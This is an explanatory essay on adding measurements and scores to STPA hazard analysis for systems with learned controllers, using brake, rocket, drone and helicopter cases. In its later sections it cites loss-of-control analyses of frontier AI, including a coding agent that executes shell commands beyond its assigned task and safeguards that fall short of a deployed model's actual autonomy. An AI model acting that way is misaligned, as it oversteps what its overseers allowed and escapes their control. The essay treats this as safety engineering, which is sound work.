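# Adding measurements and scores to STPA hazard analysis for AI-controlled systems

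## What STPA does and what kinds of score could be added to it

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could hurt people, wreck equipment or fail at its mission, ideally before they build it. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her model of how accidents happen. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to carry it out. Aviation, defence and car companies use STPA widely. It produces lists of commands that would be dangerous in particular circumstances, ways each could come about, and constraints the design has to meet, but these lists include no figure for how safe the system is.

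Engineers have mostly tolerated this gap, but it is more of a problem when the controller is a neural network. Nobody can read the network's rules, so people learn about its behaviour mostly from testing, which produces numbers.

### Accidents without a broken part

In older hazard analysis methods, such as fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis, engineers divide a system into components, estimate how likely each is to fail, and combine the estimates. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if the components operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole system. There must also be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and engineers must be able to examine the interactions two at a time and merge them into a composite value. These conditions hold for an aircraft's weight. They roughly held for the safety of electromechanical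 machinery, but they hold much less well for systems that use software.

The Mars Polar Lander is one example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as very sensitive sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface, even though the sensors, software and engines all worked as designed.

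*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) examines a larger case, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. This had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. Gas formed and the pressure rose. Liquid in a separation vessel passed its maximum level, so an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep the liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor burst even though the protection devices had worked as designed.

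Leveson concludes that safety is a control problem. A controller, human or automatic, sends commands (control actions) to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses commands using a process model, which is its estimate of the process's current state. Losses occur when this loop fails to keep the system within its safety constraints, and a broken part is only one possible cause. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise states that a system with AI in it can suffer a loss even when every component in the loop operates properly. Leveson accordingly defines risk by "the power of the controls to enforce the safety constraints" and leaves the probability of failure out of the definition. An STPA score that summed component reliabilities would therefore not measure risk as Leveson defines it.

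### The four steps, on an aircraft's wheel brakes

Leveson and Thomas teach STPA using an airliner's wheel brakes as an example, and one line of reasoning from that example is enough to show the whole method.

The analysis starts by defining its purpose. Stakeholders name the losses they will not accept, here loss of life or injury (L-1 in the handbook's numbering). The analysts then name hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. For example, the aircraft may come too close to other objects on the ground (H-4). Designers must be able to influence a hazard, so a release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant counts as one but the wind direction does not. Because H-4 is broad, the analysts split it into narrower hazards, including insufficient deceleration on landing, after a rejected takeoff or while taxiing (H-4.1). They then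 restate the hazards as safety constraints. H-4.1 becomes the constraint that the aircraft must start slowing within a set time after landing or a rejected takeoff, and at no less than a set rate (SC-6.1). Leveson and Thomas leave both values as "TBD".

Those two blanks are thresholds whose values have yet to be set, and such blanks recur in the handbook's later constraints on how late and how weakly the brakes may come on. Ordinary STPA therefore already has places for measured limits on single constraints, but it has no rule for deriving a statement about the whole aircraft from a set of such limits.

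In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure. The flight crew is at the top, the physical brakes are at the bottom, and a computer called the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU) is between them. Arrows pointing down are commands, and arrows pointing up are feedback. The analysts also assign responsibilities to each controller. One of the BSCU's is to brake automatically on landing, a function called Autobrake. To do this, its process model has to register that the aircraft has landed, which requires feedback, for instance from switches that detect weight on the wheels. An arrow does not guarantee that a command will be followed or that feedback will arrive.

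The third step takes each command and looks for the contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways a control action can be unsafe:

1. The controller does not provide it. Autobrake is armed and gives no brake command during the landing roll (UCA-1).
2. The controller provides it where it does harm. Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff, or brakes too weakly on landing, or brakes one side more than the other.
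3. It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. Autobrake brakes more than the permitted number of seconds after touchdown.
4. It stops too soon or lasts too long. Autobrake releases the brakes before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed.

Leveson and Thomas call these categories provably complete. The last category applies only to commands that have a duration. Every unsafe control action (UCA) must include its context, because designers would never have included a command that was dangerous in every context. Each UCA is then turned into a constraint on the controller. For example, UCA-1 becomes "Autobrake must provide the brake command during the landing roll when armed" (C-1).

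The analysts do not judge likelihood at this point. A UCA stays on the list even if the crew would probably notice and brake by hand, or a backup system exists for exactly that case. The reasoning is that nobody would deliberately design a brake computer to misbehave just because it had a backup. This is sensible for writing requirements, but it means the length of a UCA list is almost no indication of how often anything goes wrong.

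In the fourth step, the analyst identifies loss scenarios by working backward from a UCA to its possible causes. For example, Autobrake may not send a brake command during a landing roll because it has received no touchdown signal and its process model still has the aircraft in the air. The signal may be missing because the wheels are skimming over water on a wet runway and turning too slowly to register a landing, because filtering delays the wheel-speed signal, because a crosswind landing leaves the switches giving conflicting readings, or because a sensor has failed. (The handbook's scenario pages list this UCA as number 2.) In a second type of scenario, the controller gives the right command but it has no effect, for instance because the hydraulic pressure is too low or because the aircraft slides even though the brakes grip. A wet runway can contribute to both types, so a team that fixed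 only the touchdown signal would still have to deal with the aircraft sliding under braking.

The result is a chain that anyone can follow in either direction, from the wet runway to the missing Autobrake command to the insufficient deceleration to the possible deaths. Any numbers added to STPA will have to be attached to the links of that chain.

### Where a learned part sits in the loop

An AI-enabled control system has at least one part in its control loop that was trained on data or experience, rather than following rules that somebody wrote. Such parts are already common in industry. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, lists examples at nearly every level of a plant. Some local controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance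 loads or hold a known safe state. At higher levels, models analyse plant data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators or recommend actions to them.

The analysis depends on which job the learned part does. A part used for sensing turns raw signals into information about the process. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analyses one such part, an object detector on an autonomous underwater vehicle. When a part like this makes an error, the controller's process model may be wrong even if its rules are correct. In the aircraft example, a network that estimated touchdown would replace the wheel switches, and its errors would go into the scenarios for UCA-1.

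A part that decides produces the commands itself, so its mistakes are the UCAs. One example is the main case study of Qi and colleagues, an emergency braking system for cars controlled by a network trained through reinforcement learning (trial and error for a numerical reward). Another is the simulated delivery drone in *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), whose network maps observations directly to actions and so gives the analyst no separate process model to inspect. The four ways a command can be unsafe apply fairly easily to the drone, which may fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there is none, swerve too late, or swerve too weakly. *RL-STPA* puts the weak swerve under "stopped too soon, applied too long", whereas the handbook puts weak braking under commands that do harm when given. This difference is harmless in a list of requirements, but it would matter in a score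 that counted UCAs by type, because two competent teams could get different totals from the same behaviour.

A learned part may also supervise a process or another controller, raising an alarm, recommending a correction or stepping in. If it only advises, the human operator remains the controller and the model's output is part of the feedback the operator receives. In their guidance, the agencies prefer this advisory role in most plants. They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there. When a human supervises a fast learned controller, the two may work at very different speeds, a difficulty that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* places among UCAs of timing and duration.

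Analysts have recently applied STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses the same four types of unsafe control action. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists eight hazards. In one of them, the deployed model is the system that needs controlling, and the safeguards do not match its actual capabilities or autonomy.

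STPA analyses of systems with learned parts have rarely produced numerical results. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to such systems and recorded what each analysis produced. All 31 produced safety requirements, four added test cases, and four added new system architectures. Their table of outputs lists no scores, although a few of the papers combined STPA with quantitative techniques, such as fault trees.

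### Four kinds of number

A "safety score" could mean an ordinal rank, a measured rate, a probability of loss or a weighted composite. These four look alike on the page, but arithmetic that is valid for one can be meaningless for another.

An ordinal rank only puts findings in order. STPA almost supplies one already. Leveson and Thomas point out that stakeholders can rank the losses, and because every result traces back to a loss, the results inherit that ranking. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* records the hazards behind each UCA partly for this purpose. But the ranking can be very coarse. All six of the handbook's UCAs for Autobrake trace to parts of H-4, and therefore to the same three losses, so they all receive the same rank.

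A team can sort ranked findings, count how many fall in each class, and report a median. It cannot validly add, average or multiply the ranks, because the distances between them have no meaning. Suppose the team labels severity 1 for minor, 2 for serious and 3 for fatal. One design has two serious findings open, and another has one minor and one fatal. Both average 2, but that tie depends on the choice of labels. If the team relabels fatal as 10, which keeps the order, the second design averages 5.5 and looks far worse. If it relabels serious as 2.9 instead, the first looks worse.

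A measured rate is a count of events divided by a count of opportunities, under stated conditions. Senczyszyn and colleagues flew their drone past an obstacle 20 times at each of five wind levels. It succeeded every time in still air and at 2.25 metres per second, 95 per cent of the time at 4.5, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. Rates have a true zero, so differences and ratios are meaningful. The drone failed nine times as often at 9 metres per second as at 4.5, but that ratio is unreliable because there was only one failure at the lower speed. We can also compute a rate's sampling error. If the trials are independent, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of nearly 14 per cent.

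Combining rates takes more care. The plain average over the five wind levels is 78 per cent, which applies where each level occurs a fifth of the time. Elsewhere, each rate must be weighted by how often its wind level occurs. Multiplying the success rates for takeoff, obstacle avoidance and landing would give the success rate of a whole mission only if each phase had been tested from the states in which the previous one ends. The avoidance tests did not meet this condition, because they began at a fixed distance from the obstacle.

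A rate's usefulness also depends on how success is defined. The drone was supposed to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In the still-air flights past a single tree, it broke that limit without crashing, and its success rate was still 100 per cent. That rate measures how often the drone got past the tree, but an STPA analyst would want to know how often it kept to the safety constraint.

The third candidate, a probability of loss, is a prediction of how likely a loss is in a given flight, hour or year. Aviation sets targets of a similar form for dangerous conditions. Leveson and Thomas quote an industry standard under which loss of all wheel braking during landing or rejected takeoff should be less likely than 5 in 10 million per flight, but they reject such targets for systems that rely heavily on software.

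Here the whole calculus of probability is available, provided its conditions hold. Probabilities of events that exclude one another add up. Probabilities along a chain multiply, so long as each is conditional on everything before it. For a single UCA the chain would run:

$$P(\text{loss}) = P(\text{context}) \times P(\text{UCA} \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{UCA, context}) \times P(\text{loss} \mid \text{hazard, UCA, context})$$

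An STPA analysis names the terms of this product and gives a value for none of them. Testing can sometimes supply the second. For the third, Senczyszyn and colleagues follow the worst-case habit of the method and assume that a UCA always leads to its hazard, which amounts to setting that term to one. This yields a cautious bound. The chance that at least one UCA on the list brings about a hazard is no greater than the sum of the chances of the UCAs themselves:

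$$P(\text{hazard through a listed UCA}) \le \sum_i P(\text{UCA}_i)$$

The bound holds whether or not the UCAs are independent. It does not cover UCAs that nobody thought of, or any scenario in which the command was right but the brakes did not grip.

That leaves the weighted composite, which is probably what most people picture when they hear the word "score". It takes several measurements, converts each to a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds:

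$$S = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a measurement, $v_i$ the conversion and $w_i$ the weight. Senczyszyn and colleagues use a building block of this sort when they penalise their drone by $-5 \times (0.25 - d)/0.25$, with $d$ the distance to the obstacle in metres. At 0.20 metres the penalty is −1, and at contact it is −5. Alone, this is just a distance in other units. Once somebody adds it to a reward for reaching the target, the 5 becomes a price, the amount of progress that makes up for a given breach.

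Each weight in a composite score sets how much improvement on one item makes up for a loss on another, so adding the items is legitimate only where such trades are acceptable. Equal steps on each converted scale must also be worth the same wherever they fall, which rules out using raw ranks, and the value of improving one item must not depend on the levels of the others. When all these conditions hold, the composite can order systems scored with the same weights and conversions, and the differences between their scores are meaningful. A score of 80 does not mean that a system is twice as safe as one with a score of 40, and neither score is a probability.

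Composite scores are a problem for safety constraints because they let a good result on one measure offset a bad result on another. With equal weights, a drone that always keeps to its speed limit and always delivers on target, but gets past obstacles only 55 per cent of the time, scores 85 out of 100. The constraints in an STPA analysis must all hold, however, and good delivery does not compensate for hitting obstacles. The lowest of the three figures, or a list of which constraints passed, would reflect the analysis more closely. A composite may still be useful for choosing among designs that already meet every constraint.

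The question is whether numbers of these kinds can be added to an STPA analysis of a learned controller so that the person deciding on its release learns something they could not learn from the lists alone. If so, the remaining questions are which numbers to add, at which links of the chain, and how much of the evidence comes from learned controllers rather than conventional machinery.

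## Choosing what the score is for, and whether to use probabilities

The kind of number worth adding depends on the decision people will use it to make. The developers of the simulated delivery drone could use a score to decide which faults to fix first, choose between two versions of its network, decide whether it may fly over a street, or make it turn back when the wind rises. A number good enough for scheduling repairs can be useless for deciding whether the drone may fly over a street.

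### Four uses of a score

The easiest use of a score is deciding what to fix first. A team with thirty open findings and time to fix ten needs only a score that ranks them roughly correctly. The score does not need a unit or a zero point. Ranking mistakes matter only when they move a finding across the cut-off, so if the third and fifth findings swap places, the team still fixes both. But the score must distinguish between findings, and the plain trace from command to loss could not do that for the six Autobrake UCAs.

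When engineers compare designs, they have to calculate every candidate's score in the same way and from the same hazards. If cost matters, the size of the difference between scores also has to be meaningful, because a ranking alone can't show whether the better design is worth another million. An error that affects all the candidates alike mostly cancels out. If a simulator makes every gust a little too gentle, both versions of the drone's network look better than they are, but the better one probably still wins. Errors that favour one candidate are the dangerous ones. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* (Rising and Leveson, 2018) reports that engineers usually leave software out of fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of component faults). A design that moves a job from hardware to software could then look safer only because its fault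 tree no longer includes failures in that job.

A release decision depends on whether the design is safe enough, and there may be no other design to compare it with. The score therefore needs a scale that means something outside the project, such as casualties per flight, and an acceptable limit on that scale. If the simulator's gusts are too gentle, the resulting error no longer cancels out as it can when two designs are compared, so all of it affects the decision. Whoever approves the release also needs the pessimistic end of the estimate and a list of what the estimate leaves out.

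The last use is steering a running system, where the machine calculates the score and acts on it. *RiskStructures* (Gleirscher, 2021) offers an algebra for building such controllers out of "risk factors" and applies it to automated driving and to robots that work beside people. This score can use only current sensor readings. It must be ready in time to act on and must cover the next few seconds, so a fleet's yearly average is no help. A controller that picks actions to keep the score low also tends to end up in states where the score underestimates the risk.

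Release is the use for which a probability of loss seems most natural, and it is also where the objections to probabilities matter most.

### The case against likelihoods

Leveson (2004) already made this argument in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, objecting that software errors, complex human decisions and organisational causes are hard to include in accident models built on failure events. Rising and Leveson later applied the objection to rockets, where the accident record gives it some support.

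Rising and Leveson call software pure design and say that it does not fail, "and certainly not randomly". An engineer can calculate a failure rate for a pump from the spread of times at which a thousand identical pumps wear out, but code does not wear out. In a 1999 launch of a Titan rocket with a Centaur upper stage, the flight software contained a wrongly entered constant for filtering the roll rate. The stage lost control, used up the hydrazine for its thrusters and left a Milstar satellite in an unusable orbit. Every copy of that file would have caused the same loss of control on every flight. In her 2026 paper, Leveson attributes most software-related losses to the requirements, because the developers either made wrong or incomplete assumptions about the system or did not provide for one of its states. Writing the code more carefully does not fix either problem, and neither does adding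 a second computer that runs the same code. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 in 1996, the active and backup inertial reference systems ran identical software, and the rocket lost all its guidance and attitude information.

Hardware failures are often not independent either, although fault trees usually treat them as if they were. Suppose each of two thrusters fails on one flight in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. But if a single cause can disable both thrusters, the true figure can be as high as one in a thousand, so multiplying the two probabilities can understate the risk by up to a factor of a thousand. In 2014, two attitude thrusters on a Russian Fregat upper stage failed together because their hydrazine froze in a feed system that shared a support structure with cold helium lines.

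Timing is also a difficulty, because an engineer can put probabilities into a fault tree only after the design is complete. Rising and Leveson cite an earlier finding that designers make 70 to 80 per cent of their safety-related decisions at the concept stage, so the first such tree can influence at most 30 per cent of them. A team could get round this by waiting, at some expense, but waiting would not help if, as Rising and Leveson also claim, nobody can ever know the likelihood of a hazard in a software-intensive system.

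What happens when people estimate likelihoods anyway? Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, a 2019 article, looks at the most common tool for doing so. A risk matrix has severity on one axis and likelihood on the other, and the analyst reads the risk from the cell where the two meet. This is the version in MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
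|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated "loss of displayed flight state information" catastrophic but improbable, which makes it a medium risk in this table. The assessors considered only two mitigations, redundant hardware and rigorous software development. An STPA analysis of the same helicopter found realistic ways for this loss to happen, and for every other failure the assessors had dismissed as improbable. The assessors also considered each failure separately. A crew in poor visibility that loses its altitude, heading and airspeed readings all at once may crash, even if each loss looks harmless on its own.

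Leveson's other case is a naval vessel with a software-intensive positioning system. Its owners relied on the official assessment and ignored the STPA analysis, and within two months the ship had collided with a nuclear submarine. She says the scenario "sounds like" one that the STPA analysis had identified. She calls her evidence anecdotal, which seems right, because a single collision cannot show that an estimated likelihood was wrong, and two projects picked by a critic of the matrix are not a representative sample. The projects do show that an estimate can go wrong by leaving out causes that have no failure record.

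People are also poor at estimating likelihood from memory. Drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Leveson explains that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of a way it might happen, and consider it nearly impossible if they can't think of one. Published tables are not necessarily more accurate. The tables that Rising and Leveson reproduce for launch risk give a person under high stress between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10 chance of error per task, regardless of how well the controls are laid out.

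### The case for using them

Someone still has to decide whether the rocket may fly. US launch authorities do this with numerical limits, and Rising and Leveson list the typical ones as of 2018. The expected number of casualties among the public was not to exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch, and the limit for any one individual was 1 in a million. An expected number of casualties is a sum over the kinds of accident that could happen:

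$$E = \sum_i p_i \, n_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the launch ends in accident $i$ and $n_i$ is the average number of people it would hurt. A ranking cannot show whether a launch meets such a limit, and neither can a list of unsafe control actions.

Flight records usually cannot show it either. If the one accident that matters would hurt two people on average, its probability must stay below 1 in 20,000. Showing that from flight records alone, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 60,000 flights without such an accident. The figure therefore has to come from a model that relies on the kind of assumption Rising and Leveson criticize.

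A partial solution is to set the unknown term to one. The operator assumes that the guidance software will certainly send the rocket off course, and relies on a separate system to destroy it in flight. The tables in Rising and Leveson give an emergency shutdown system a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If that figure held for the destruct system, the launch would meet the limit wherever a stray rocket would hurt no more than 0.1 people on average, which in practice probably means launching over the sea. The calculation still needs a failure rate for the destruct system, though, and Rising and Leveson note that autonomous flight termination, which depends on software, is becoming more popular.

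The next argument is that probabilistic risk assessment helps a project decide where to spend its money. According to NASA's requirements for the method, it identifies the events that contribute most to risk, so that resources go to those rather than to items that hardly matter. A list of UCAs doesn't show which ones contribute most to risk, and no project has the money to treat hundreds of findings as equally urgent.

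A team that declines to estimate likelihoods still acts on some estimate of them. Suppose it can afford only one of two fixes, which cost the same and address equally harmful scenarios. Whichever it picks, it is acting as if that fix will prevent more losses. Leaving the estimate unwritten mainly makes it harder to challenge. Leveson makes such judgements herself when she describes some of the Black Hawk scenarios as "realistic and relatively likely".

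The point about randomness also proves less than it appears to, because a program that always misbehaves on certain inputs will misbehave as often as those inputs occur. The Mars Polar Lander's software was deterministic, and it would have shut the engines down early on every descent in which the unfolding legs gave a false signal that lasted long enough. Such misbehavior therefore has a frequency, though that frequency depends on the conditions of use as well as on the program. Leveson could reply that nobody knows in advance which inputs cause the misbehavior. That is a strong reply, but it is about what engineers can find out and has little to do with whether software wears out.

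The two sides seem to disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both can accept that failure records for old hardware leave out much of what now causes accidents. Leveson also says that estimates of likelihood improve as the scenarios behind them become more comprehensive, which would make little sense if all such estimates were worthless. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can estimate the likelihood of a software-related hazard well enough for the estimate to improve decisions. Leveson reports that the few scientific evaluations of probabilistic risk analysis had poor results, and that she knows of no evaluation of the risk matrix. That should lower confidence in a calculated probability of loss, but it does not show that her alternative does better, since she cites no evaluation of it either.

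NASA may be moving to a position in between. *Implementing an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Approach to Safety and Mission Success* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard that the agency is developing for space flight. As the title suggests, risk estimates would inform a decision that also rests on an argued case for safety.

### Strength of controls in place of likelihood

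Leveson wants to keep the risk matrix and change what goes into it. Yoo and Gregorian (2021) take the same position in *Leveraging STPA to Create an Improved Risk Matrix*, and the US Army supported their work. They say the matrix relies too much on probability and reliability theory but is so widely used that it is worth improving.

Leveson's first change is to rate hazards instead of component failures. The Black Hawk assessment included a failure of the auxiliary power unit, which the crew needs to de-ice the rotor blades when a generator is down. The STPA analysis found that the blades could also ice up if the unit worked but the crew did not switch it on. Rating the hazard covers both causes of icing, not only the failure. Severity is also easier to rate, because each hazard is already linked to losses that the stakeholders have ranked.

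The second change replaces likelihood with the strength of the controls that designers could put in place against each cause. Leveson suggests four ranks, with 1 the strongest:

1. Designers can eliminate the cause, with high assurance.
2. The design can make the cause rarer or keep it under control.
3. The system or its operators can detect the cause when it occurs and limit the harm.
4. Only training and procedures are available.

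In one of the Black Hawk's UCAs, the crew does not push the pedals far enough to counter the main rotor's torque. If faulty instruments are the cause, redundant instruments would probably get a 2. If the crew misunderstands how the flight controls will respond to its inputs, better displays may help, but a project that relied on training alone would get a 4. Leveson admits that the scale may be too simple. She suggests also rating how well a control works within its rank, and giving credit for combinations such as a design feature backed by training.

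An engineer can use these ranks before there is anything to test, and they encourage better design, since improving a 4 means finding something stronger than training. But they reflect only how well the controls catch a cause, and a hazard's likelihood also depends on how often the cause occurs. Suppose one landing in ten is on a wet runway, a touchdown sensor fails on one landing in 100,000, and the controls catch 99 out of 100 cases of each. The wet runway then gets through once in a thousand landings and the failed sensor once in ten million, yet both get the same rank. Leveson acknowledges assuming that stronger controls make a hazard less likely, and argues that this is better than making up probabilities "out of thin air". That may well be right, but a team that has weather records for its runway would discard good information if it used only the ranks.

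Leveson also does not discuss learned controllers, and it isn't obvious how the scale applies to them. A cause inside a neural network will rarely qualify for rank 1, because nobody can find the faulty rule and delete it. Retraining might count as a 2 if tests confirm that it worked. A separate monitor that overrides the network seems to be a 3, and an instruction to the operator to keep watch is a 4. On this reading, most learned controllers would get poor ranks for their internal causes, and a designer could do better only by changing the system around the network. That seems like sensible advice, but Leveson reports no test of the ranks against accident records for learned or conventional controllers.

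### The Overall Residual Safety-Risk Metric

Leveson and her colleagues had already built a full composite score on the same idea. Rising and Leveson list an "Overall Residual Safety-Risk Metric" among their abbreviations, and Leveson explains that it came from a NASA contract to compare architectures for future crewed space exploration. *Incorporating safety risk in early system architecture trade studies* (Dulac and Leveson, 2009) almost certainly describes the same work. It presents a hazard analysis that engineers can carry out before they choose a design, using NASA's exploration plans as the example.

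The system engineers had generated hundreds of feasible architectures and wanted to consider safety alongside mass and other factors when choosing among them. Past missions were little help because the technology was new, as were some of the hazards, such as nuclear power for the spacecraft and rovers. The analysts listed hazards for each phase of a mission, along with general ones such as fire or loss of life support. They rated the worst loss each hazard could cause to people, to the mission and to equipment. Experts then rated how far designers could mitigate each hazard, rather than how likely it was. They rated a mitigation's cost and difficulty as low, medium or high, and its effectiveness from 1 to 4. Software used weighted averages to combine the mitigation and severity factors into one number per architecture.

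Leveson describes this combination in words and refers readers to *Engineering a Safer World*, her 2012 book, for a detailed example. A simple formula that fits the description, though not necessarily the one the study used, is an average of the mitigation ratings weighted by severity:

$$R = \frac{\sum_h s_h \, m_h}{\sum_h s_h}$$

Here $s_h$ is the severity of hazard $h$ and $m_h$ is its mitigation rating, where 4 is the weakest, so a low $R$ is good. This version leaves out the cost ratings.

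Suppose a mission has two hazards, an explosion at launch with severity 4 and the loss of a rover with severity 2. Architecture A has weak mitigation against the explosion (4) and strong mitigation against losing the rover (1). Architecture B has fairly good mitigation against the explosion (2) and weak mitigation against losing the rover (4). A scores (16 + 2)/6 = 3.0 and B scores (8 + 8)/6 = 2.7, so B wins with the lower score. But the ratings only give the order of the levels. Without changing their judgements, the experts could have labelled their second-best level 3 and their third-best 3.5, with the ends of the scale unchanged. A would still score 3.0, but B would score 3.3, so A would come first despite its weak mitigation against the explosion.

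Leveson makes this complaint about the risk matrix. She says that ordinal scales rule out sophisticated calculation with the entries, and that changing the scale can change the answer. A weighted average of 1-to-4 ratings has the same problem. The metric avoids her main objection because it uses no failure histories or invented probabilities, but it still requires judgement about likelihood when setting the mitigation ratings and weights. Anyone who uses such a metric should at least try other plausible labels and weights to see whether the same architecture still ranks first.

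A team can usefully keep binding safety constraints out of a weighted score, as the NASA study did. The analysts at first included damage to the environments of Earth and other planets as a fourth kind of loss. The project managers then decided that every mission must comply with NASA's planetary protection standards, so the analysts removed that loss from the score. This prevented a mission from offsetting planetary contamination with less damage to its equipment.

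A second NASA project, on new software tools for air traffic controllers, is perhaps a closer precedent for replacing a conventional controller with a learned one. Air traffic control was already very safe and the aim was not to make it less so, so Leveson and her colleagues scored changes from the existing system. Their criteria included whether a new tool would reduce safety margins, cause controllers to lose situation awareness or the skills they need as a backup, or introduce new kinds of failure that are hard to control, and whether it could disable existing protections. They rated most criteria as high, medium or low, turned the ratings into numbers and weighted them by importance. The arithmetic has the same weakness as before. But questions about change are easier to answer than questions about absolute risk, and an operator about to install a neural network can answer most of them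 before seeing any test results.

### Whether a learned controller has a failure rate

A trained network is software, so Rising and Leveson's argument should apply to it. After training, most networks give the same output for the same input, and they do not wear out. But anyone can run one in a simulator a few hundred times and count its mistakes, as the drone's developers did.

Engineers could always have sampled ordinary software too, but they usually fix the bugs they find in hand-written code, and the remaining bugs are often too rare to count. A learned controller makes mistakes often enough to count, and its developers cannot remove them one by one. Sampling therefore answers part of the objection that "software does not fail randomly". It gives a usable estimate of how often the network issues an unsafe command under the test conditions, and the objection is not a reason to reject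 that estimate.

It doesn't resolve the rest of the objection. An error in the requirements carries over directly into the rate, much as the drone's breaches of the clearance limit didn't show in its perfect record in still air.

The failure rate can also change with the conditions of use, even if the network stays the same. The drone fails 45 per cent of the time in a wind of 9 metres per second. If a route has that wind on one day in a hundred and still air otherwise, the overall failure rate is about 0.5 per cent. If it has that wind on one day in ten, the rate is 4.5 per cent. The Ariane 5 also used existing software under new conditions. Its inertial software came from the Ariane 4, and nobody had tested key functions under simulated Ariane 5 flight conditions. A failure rate sampled from Ariane 4 flights would not have predicted the Ariane 5's failure forty seconds after launch.

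Sampling does not make errors independent either. Suppose a camera network misses an obstacle in 1 per cent of frames, and the obstacle is in view for ten frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing it in all ten would be one in $10^{20}$. If instead one obstacle in a hundred is of a kind the network never recognises, the chance is still 1 per cent. Two networks trained on the same pictures may well share this blind spot, and the second would then add little protection, like the second inertial unit on the Ariane 5.

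The number of trials needed also limits what sampling can show. If a test produces no failures in $n$ independent runs, the true failure rate is below about $3/n$ at 95 per cent confidence, so 300 clean runs support a claim of less than 1 in 100. To support the aviation target of 5 in 10 million for loss of wheel braking, a tester would need about 6 million clean runs, in a simulator whose accuracy was beyond dispute. Sampling can expose a bad controller quickly, but on its own it will rarely establish the very low rates that regulators want for catastrophic events.

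A sampled rate can estimate one term of the product in the previous section, the probability of a UCA given its context. Rising and Leveson's argument would lead one to expect less than this, but the rate is still far from being a probability of loss. STPA also helps with the sampling. Each UCA names the context in which the command would be dangerous, so a tester can run the controller in that context and report a separate rate for each one. If the analysts missed a context, it will have no rate, and an average over the contexts they found won't show that one is missing.

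## Analysing a learned controller: which assumptions of STPA fail

Test rates cover only the contexts that analysts thought to list. STPA was developed around controllers like Autobrake, and it assumes that analysts can list a controller's commands, inspect its process model, rely on its rules not changing, define correct behaviour, and describe the worst conditions it will meet. None of these assumptions holds fully for conventional software. A learned controller can break any of them, and which ones it breaks depends heavily on the kind of learning used.

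*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three systems that learn in different ways. The simplest uses linear regression to predict late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in premature babies at a Dutch hospital, so that doctors can start tests before they would otherwise suspect it. The second, under development in Canada, uses reinforcement learning to set insulin doses for people with an artificial pancreas, with no human in the loop. The third is a text-to-image generator of the kind artists use for storyboards. Rismani followed the handbook's steps on each system, with help from people who build or use them, and wrote up the changes STPA needed as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

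Qi and colleagues studied a single system, the emergency brake for cars, in more depth. Of the 31 papers in their survey, 29 modelled only the system in operation. Their extended method, DeepSTPA, adds the stages of development to the control structure, from preparing the data or simulator through training and evaluation to deployment. It also adds the layers inside the network.

### Listing the commands

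For many learned controllers, listing the commands is no harder than it is for Autobrake. The insulin controller sets a dose, and the braking network picks from a fixed set of actions. The designers choose these outputs before training. Training affects when the network issues each command but can't add new ones.

The assumption fails when the output is text, code or images. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* analyses a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software, inside a company that develops AI. It lists writing code and executing shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, as the agent's two control actions. A shell command can delete a file, start a server or send an email, so this one control action covers most of what a computer can do. One UCA is that the agent "executes shell commands that exceed scope of assigned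 task". This probably covers every harmful command, but nobody can test for it until someone defines the task's scope. Rismani and colleagues add that generative systems may develop capabilities that amount to new control actions, which would then be missing from the list.

A coverage score hides this problem. Suppose a team reports that its controller has passed tests for all 20 UCAs on its list. An engineer then connects the model to a tool for sending messages. The controller can now do harm in ways nobody has analysed, but the score is still 100 per cent. The bound from adding up UCA probabilities has the same defect.

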